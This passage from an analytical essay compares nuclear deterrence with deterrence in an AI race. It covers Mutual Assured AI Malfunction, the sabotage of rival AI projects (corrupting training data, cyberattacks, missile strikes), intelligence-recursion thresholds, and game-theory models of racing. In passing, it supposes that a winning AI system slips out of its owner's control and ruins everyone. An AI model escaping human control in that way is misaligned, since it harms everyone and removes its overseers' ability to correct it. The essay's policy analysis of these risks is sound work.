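Possession has been much less effective against limited attacks, where a nuclear threat is hard to believe. North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982. Nuclear weapons also haven't stopped countries from retaliating when a nuclear power attacks them, or prevented the indirect conflict that Atwell and Logan measure. A better posture or longer reach might deter somewhat more limited attacks, but even large, secure arsenals haven't stopped them.

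The deterrent effect of a state's first few weapons is harder to judge, because few states with only a handful have faced an enemy that seriously considered destroying them. The Soviet Union considered a strike on China's nuclear facilities in 1969 and didn't carry it out, but China's size and enormous army were also reasons for caution. North Korea's first bombs may have protected it after its first test in 2006, but its artillery had been able to bombard Seoul for decades, and the United States had already decided in 1994 not to attack its nuclear plants.

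## Whether the reasoning carries over to AI

People who write about AI and war often compare superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human experts in nearly all intellectual work, to the bomb. They may mean that a country with very advanced AI would be safer from attack, as a country with nuclear weapons may be. Or they may mean that governments can keep a rival from getting such AI by threatening to sabotage its project. Disputes after a state acquired the bomb are relevant to the first claim, but a closer comparison for the second is attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes.

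### Whether having advanced AI would deter attack

James Fearon, whose before-and-after comparison appeared on Good Authority, also wrote the chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that nuclear weapons transformed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

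Advanced AI wouldn't give its owner this ability immediately. It is software running on chips in data centres, and Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of decisions before an army can use it. A new AI system would therefore at first add little to *c*, the damage its owner can threaten, in the deterrence condition (*g* < *p* × *c*).

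An AI system that could immediately shut down a rival's power grid would be an exception. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes such a cyberweapon among the "superweapons" that AI might produce. But the United States and China, which lead in AI, already have nuclear weapons, and a government willing to risk nuclear retaliation is unlikely to hold back for fear of a blackout. The cyberweapon would add more protection for a country without nuclear weapons.

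The prospect of superweapons could also attract attacks, because rivals would rather act before the weapons exist.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for using this danger to prevent a race is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They think that a country with sole control of superintelligence might dominate all others, and that a country that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case. If every government expects its rivals to do so, they argue, none will dare to try for sole control.

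The table lists the steps by which they expect a rival to escalate. The last column adds whether each step would meet the Correlates of War Project's definition of a militarized dispute.

| Step | Examples | Would it count as a dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | No |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, making chips fail more often | No, because it is covert |
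| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power, deleting code | Doubtful |
| Physical attack | A missile strike on a data centre or power plant | Yes, at level 4 |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI | Yes, at level 2 or above |

Hendrycks and his co-authors call MAIM the default regime because they think AI projects are already easy to damage. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

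They also propose measures to keep sabotage from turning into war. Governments would make clear how they would escalate, improve their cyberattacks so that they wouldn't need missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. The stalemate is meant to last only until governments can verify what their rivals are doing, not for decades.

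### Stopping a project and punishing its owner

A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to do terrible damage afterwards, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state stops its rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describing MAIM as preemption and comparing it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore needs no retaliation and can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. This is their answer to Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubted that MAIM could be as reliable as nuclear retaliation.

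The answer creates another problem. Iskander Rehman and his co-authors at RAND, an American research organization, object that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. It might as well try. Suppose that success would be worth *G*, the attempt costs *K*, and sabotage stops it with probability *s*. Trying is worthwhile if

(1 − *s*) × *G* > *K*

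With invented values of *G* = 1,000 and *K* = 10, sabotage would deter the attempt only if it worked more than 99 per cent of the time. The larger the prize, the more reliable sabotage has to be, and a premise of MAIM is that the prize is enormous.

The result changes if sabotage also causes other harm. If a failed attempt brought a missile attack that caused its owner another 500 in losses, sabotage would need to work only about 66 per cent of the time. But then much of the deterrent effect comes from punishment, and the rival must be willing to risk war to carry it out.

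Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to continue. Such a government would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke sabotage. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a race. Hendrycks and Khoja also believe the stronger claim that nobody would dare to start one.

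The value of sabotage also depends on how long it delays the project, as with the bombing of Iran.

### Seeing the threshold

The first Soviet nuclear test was hard to hide. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from it within a week. Other nuclear thresholds were much harder to detect, as the disagreements over Israel, South Africa and North Korea show. But even there, analysts were looking for something fairly definite, such as enough plutonium for one bomb.

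AI progress offers no obvious equivalent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI can't easily be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could therefore disagree about who was ahead and go to war, each expecting to win.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a threshold they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement. Even a tenfold increase in the speed of research would widen a country's lead quickly. If a country three months ahead began to work ten times as fast while its rival continued at the old speed, its lead would grow to a year's worth of work after one month and to more than nine years' worth after twelve.

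At this pace, a small lead might frighten a rival, but the rival would also have little time to respond. If the rival took six months to confirm that a recursion had begun, the leader would already have done five years' worth of research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the whole process might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, and that governments could set an earlier threshold if necessary.

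The start of a recursion may also be hard to recognize. AI already does part of the work of developing AI, and it could take over the rest gradually. A rival that sabotaged the project at the first sign of automation would often be attacking ordinary research, while one that waited until no people were involved might act too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that a deterrent needs a precise threshold. For example, the United States doesn't say exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. But an attacker can stay well below that threshold by not attacking the power grid at all, whereas AI companies can't stay well below a vague threshold for AI research without giving up much of their business.

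The political scientist Sarah Kreps sees long uncertainty as the main danger, according to the introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer because governments would spend less time guessing. Miles Brundage, who writes the next chapter, thinks speed is the danger because competitors skip safety and security work to save time. Their views conflict less if the race can be more open without being faster. Inspections, for example, might reduce the guessing without requiring anyone to hurry.

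AI inspections, however, are hard to arrange. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that civilian and military AI are often almost identical, so an inspector who could verify an agreement would also learn military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to use distinct hardware or other recognizable features. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest AI inspectors that examine code on site and report only whether it complies, though they admit this is speculative.

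A government would also need to know who controlled a system. In the United States, private companies develop the most advanced AI, and a rival may not believe they are independent of the government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's work as an extension of American state power.

### Threats a rival would believe

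MAIM depends on every project remaining vulnerable and has no equivalent of a second-strike capability. A government can protect its project by hiding the work, spreading it among many sites or fixing the flaws that hackers use.

The most believable acts of sabotage are also the ones that do the least damage. Spying and small cyberattacks carry little risk of war, so a rival would expect them. A missile strike on a data centre would do more damage, but the leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. A threat to do so would be hard to believe, like a nuclear threat over small stakes.

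Covert attacks can make this problem worse. Hendrycks and his co-authors favor sabotage that looks like a software fault, because training runs often go wrong anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The same attack can't do both, because engineers who think a bug ruined their training run will fix the bug and start again.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller writes that a government can protect its AI projects, threaten to retaliate for attacks on them, or reassure rivals so that they have less reason to attack. Some of these options directly contradict MAIM. Protection means fortifying the data centres that Hendrycks and his co-authors want left vulnerable. Mueller also notes that a government could make its threat of retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, whereas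 MAIM involves moving them away from cities.

The disagreement over location follows from different aims. A government that wants to deter attacks on its data centres benefits if an attack looks likely to start a war, whereas MAIM is supposed to make an attack possible without starting a war.

### Holding the capability unused

A nuclear weapon can deter for decades without leaving its silo. Its owner loses little by never using it, and rivals can tolerate an arsenal that stays in place.

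Advanced AI is valuable mainly when people use it. A government that kept a superintelligent system switched off would give up the medicines, economic growth and scientific research that justified the expense. While the system was running, however, rivals would have to worry that some of its research was military and that it was designing a more capable successor. Even if they could tolerate its current capabilities, they might fear what it would be able to do a year later.

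Cyberattacks are difficult to hold in reserve for a different reason. A rival that is shown a flaw in its software can fix it, whereas a missile remains useful after its owner shows it in a parade. A government may therefore have to choose between proving that it can sabotage a project and keeping the ability to do so.

### A race that disaster doesn't deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses game theory to argue that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. His model includes the danger that the winner loses control of its AI and ruins everyone.

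He begins with a nuclear power that is considering a first strike. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of the attempt, and *π* the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker *D*. If the attacker waits, it keeps the peace, which Tan counts as zero. Striking is worthwhile only if

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* > 0

so the prize has to be worth more than

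*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

In the AI race, *π* is the chance that the first system stays under control, and *D* is the cost to each country if it doesn't. A country that comes second gets a share *S* of the benefits if the system is safe, and suffers *D* if it isn't. Tan compares the payoff from being first with the payoff from being second:

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

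The expected harm from disaster is the same on both sides and cancels out. A country therefore prefers to be first whenever the prize is worth more than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however terrible the disaster would be. The table uses *I* = 1 and assumes that the loser gets nothing (*S* = 0).

| Chance of success (*π*) | Cost of disaster (*D*) | Smallest prize that justifies a nuclear first strike | Smallest prize that justifies racing to deploy AI |
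|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,002 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 910 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,010 | 10 |

Making nuclear war ten times as damaging raises the threshold for a first strike almost tenfold, but the AI threshold doesn't change. In what Tan calls the "suicide region", the prize is valuable enough for a country to race but not valuable enough for deployment to have a positive expected payoff. With *π* at 50 per cent and *D* at 100, this region runs from 2 to 102. If the prize is worth 50, the expected payoff is −26 for being first and −50 for being second, so each country tries to be first although both expect to lose.

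The AI case differs from the nuclear case mostly because it assumes that a country that waits will see its rival deploy, whereas a country that waits in the nuclear case is assumed to get peace. If neither country deployed AI, both would get zero, which is better than −26 or −50. A country that was sure its rival would hold back should therefore hold back too.

We can put this possibility into the model. If the rival deploys with probability *q* when the country waits, and the loser gets nothing, the threshold becomes

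(*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Tan's result is the case in which *q* is 1. With *π* at 50 per cent and *D* at 100, a 10 per cent chance that the rival holds back raises the threshold from 2 to 12. A 50 per cent chance raises it to 52, and certainty raises it to 102, the same as in the nuclear case. The size of the disaster therefore matters unless a race is unavoidable.

Tan discusses an earlier RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which cooperation can last if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that his own model begins once the race is under way. The rival's intentions are therefore decisive. Rendall and his co-authors say that China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. If they are right, setting *q* to 1 assumes a race and could help start it.

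Tan assumes that safety improves with research time but leaves the value of waiting for that improvement to future work. A country in his model can't sabotage its rival, so the model doesn't test MAIM.

The cancellation also requires both countries to expect their systems to be equally safe. If a country thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance, the threshold with *D* = 100 falls to −18, so it would deploy a system worth nothing to it just to be first. Tan calls this the saviour's trap. Here, a larger disaster makes racing more attractive. If the country thinks its own system is less safe, with the percentages reversed, the threshold rises to 27.5 and a larger disaster encourages restraint.

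Tan predicts that a limited accident wouldn't slow the race, because the winner would still take the whole prize. That prediction also depends on *q*. An accident that frightened both governments might make each more confident that the other would hold back, just as Michael Cohen thinks nuclear crises taught leaders to be careful.

Tan proposes, among other remedies, that the winner share the benefits with the loser. With *I* = 1, *D* = 100 and *π* at 50 per cent, the loser's share would have to be about 49.5 per cent to eliminate premature deployment. A 25 per cent share would raise the threshold only from 2 to 4. The winner would also have to keep its promise to share after it no longer needed the loser's cooperation.

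### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

The value of the prize depends partly on whether AI could free its owner from the fear of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI might do this by making the oceans "transparent" so that submarines can be found, locating mobile missile launchers, or designing defences against the missiles that survive a first strike. It might also produce weapons that nobody has thought of.

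Fearon thinks none of this is likely. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, aircraft, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. It couldn't rehearse the operation against a real enemy. The attacker might use AI to improve each step and still not know how likely the whole plan was to work.

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 200 weapons and the outcomes are independent. If the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. If the true figure is 99 per cent, that chance rises to 87 per cent. A leader who couldn't tell 99.9 per cent from 99 per cent would have very little idea of the risk.

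The defender can also respond without advanced AI. Fearon suggests using decoys, keeping command systems off outside networks, and moving submarines to lakes that enemy ships can't enter. A state facing an excellent missile defence could smuggle nuclear weapons into the enemy's territory or send them by sea. He acknowledges that some of these countermeasures would be extremely dangerous. He concludes that a country without advanced AI could still resist conquest and coercion over its vital interests, so being second isn't a reason to panic.

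Fearon doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of, and prefers to ask what it could not do. Rendall and his co-authors object that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They suggest that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

Fearon answers part of this well by pointing out that policies can't be compared if one may assume any ability the laws of physics allow, because some imagined weapon can defeat each of them. But his own limits on what to assume don't settle the matter either. He accepts that control of people's minds would defeat his countermeasures, and dismisses it as fanciful.

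Patell and Guest also doubt that AI could give one country lasting control over the others. They cite Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, among others, for the view that this would require several demanding technical conditions. Wildeford and Delaney question the lead itself, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursive self-improvement by AI could turn a lead of months into a decisive advantage.

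Fearon has the better argument about what a government could count on in the near future, because an attacker would need to be nearly certain that not even one of the defender's weapons would get through. A government might still act on the fear that he is wrong. Mueller stresses that leaders respond to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Fearon accepts that even a modest improvement in first-strike weapons could cause an arms race or make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis.

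### Preventive war and restraint

Preventive war over AI could happen even if no country ever builds a superweapon. Rendall and his co-authors give several reasons to doubt that it will, including that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and may be unable to eliminate a rival's programme. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the United States do the expensive research and then copy it, in which case an attack would destroy what China hoped to steal.

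These reasons would weaken if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Rendall and his co-authors compare the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to avoid a strategic setback. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A crisis there could become a war partly over AI, even if neither government would otherwise have bombed a data centre.

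American officials have given rivals reasons to worry. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. According to Rendall and his co-authors, President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his government has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a race for survival. Several governments have given assurances that humans will stay involved in nuclear launch decisions. These assurances may reduce one danger of military AI, but rivals can't learn from them how those governments would use superintelligence.

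Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise is easy to make, and the temptation to break it might be huge. If an aggressive government expected to gain 1,000 by breaking its promise and to lose 50 from the damage to its reputation, it would make the promise, wait until it had the AI, and break it. A government with peaceful intentions today may also have different leaders or ambitions once it is more powerful.

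This bargaining problem makes the years before a state gets the bomb so dangerous. Patell and Guest argue that it becomes easier to manage if the rival is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival sees a 10 per cent chance that the United States will get overwhelming power from AI, and a 20 per cent chance that it would then use this power to destroy the rival's government. If the rival counts that outcome as a loss of 10,000, its expected loss is 200. A preventive war that removes the danger for a loss of 150 looks worthwhile. If American reassurance lowers the second chance from 20 to 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to 100 and the war no longer makes sense, even though the rival still doesn't trust the United States.

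Their suggestions include public commitments, limits on how officials may use AI, and rules built into the AI systems about respecting other countries' sovereignty. They argue that restraint is worth comparing with the other strategies, without claiming it is the best. Restraint would fit badly with a public promise to win a race, since Mueller expects foreign governments to believe actions over words.

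### Which nuclear findings are useful

Estimates of how a state's disputes change after it acquires nuclear weapons provide little evidence about AI. They come from states that gained the ability to destroy cities, and the countries closest to superintelligence have had that ability for decades. No state has acquired superintelligence yet, so no one can compare a state's disputes before and after acquiring it.

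The research on states nearing the bomb is more relevant. Sobek and his co-authors found that such states are attacked more often, which supports MAIM's premise that rivals won't simply wait. But the clearest examples, Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025, had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, and the Soviet Union held back from striking China in 1969, when China had a small arsenal. MAIM relies on the threat of missile strikes if weaker sabotage fails, and this record makes such strikes on American or Chinese data centres look much less likely than the theory requires.

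Covert sabotage looks quite likely, because nuclear weapons have done little to prevent limited or indirect attacks. India's retaliation against Pakistan has grown from one crisis to the next since 2016, so governments planning to escalate shouldn't assume that a rival will accept each new step as the last.

It is hard to date a country's acquisition of nuclear weapons, most obviously South Africa's, and AI policy could face a similar problem. If an agreement forbade "superintelligence" without specifying which tests, systems and activities count, governments would disagree about what it covered and might have to settle the question during a crisis.

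Militarized dispute data would be a poor test of whether MAIM was working, since two AI programmes could be locked in a fierce but covert contest while the number of disputes stayed flat or fell. Researchers would need records of failed training runs, intrusions and damaged equipment, which companies and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep secret.
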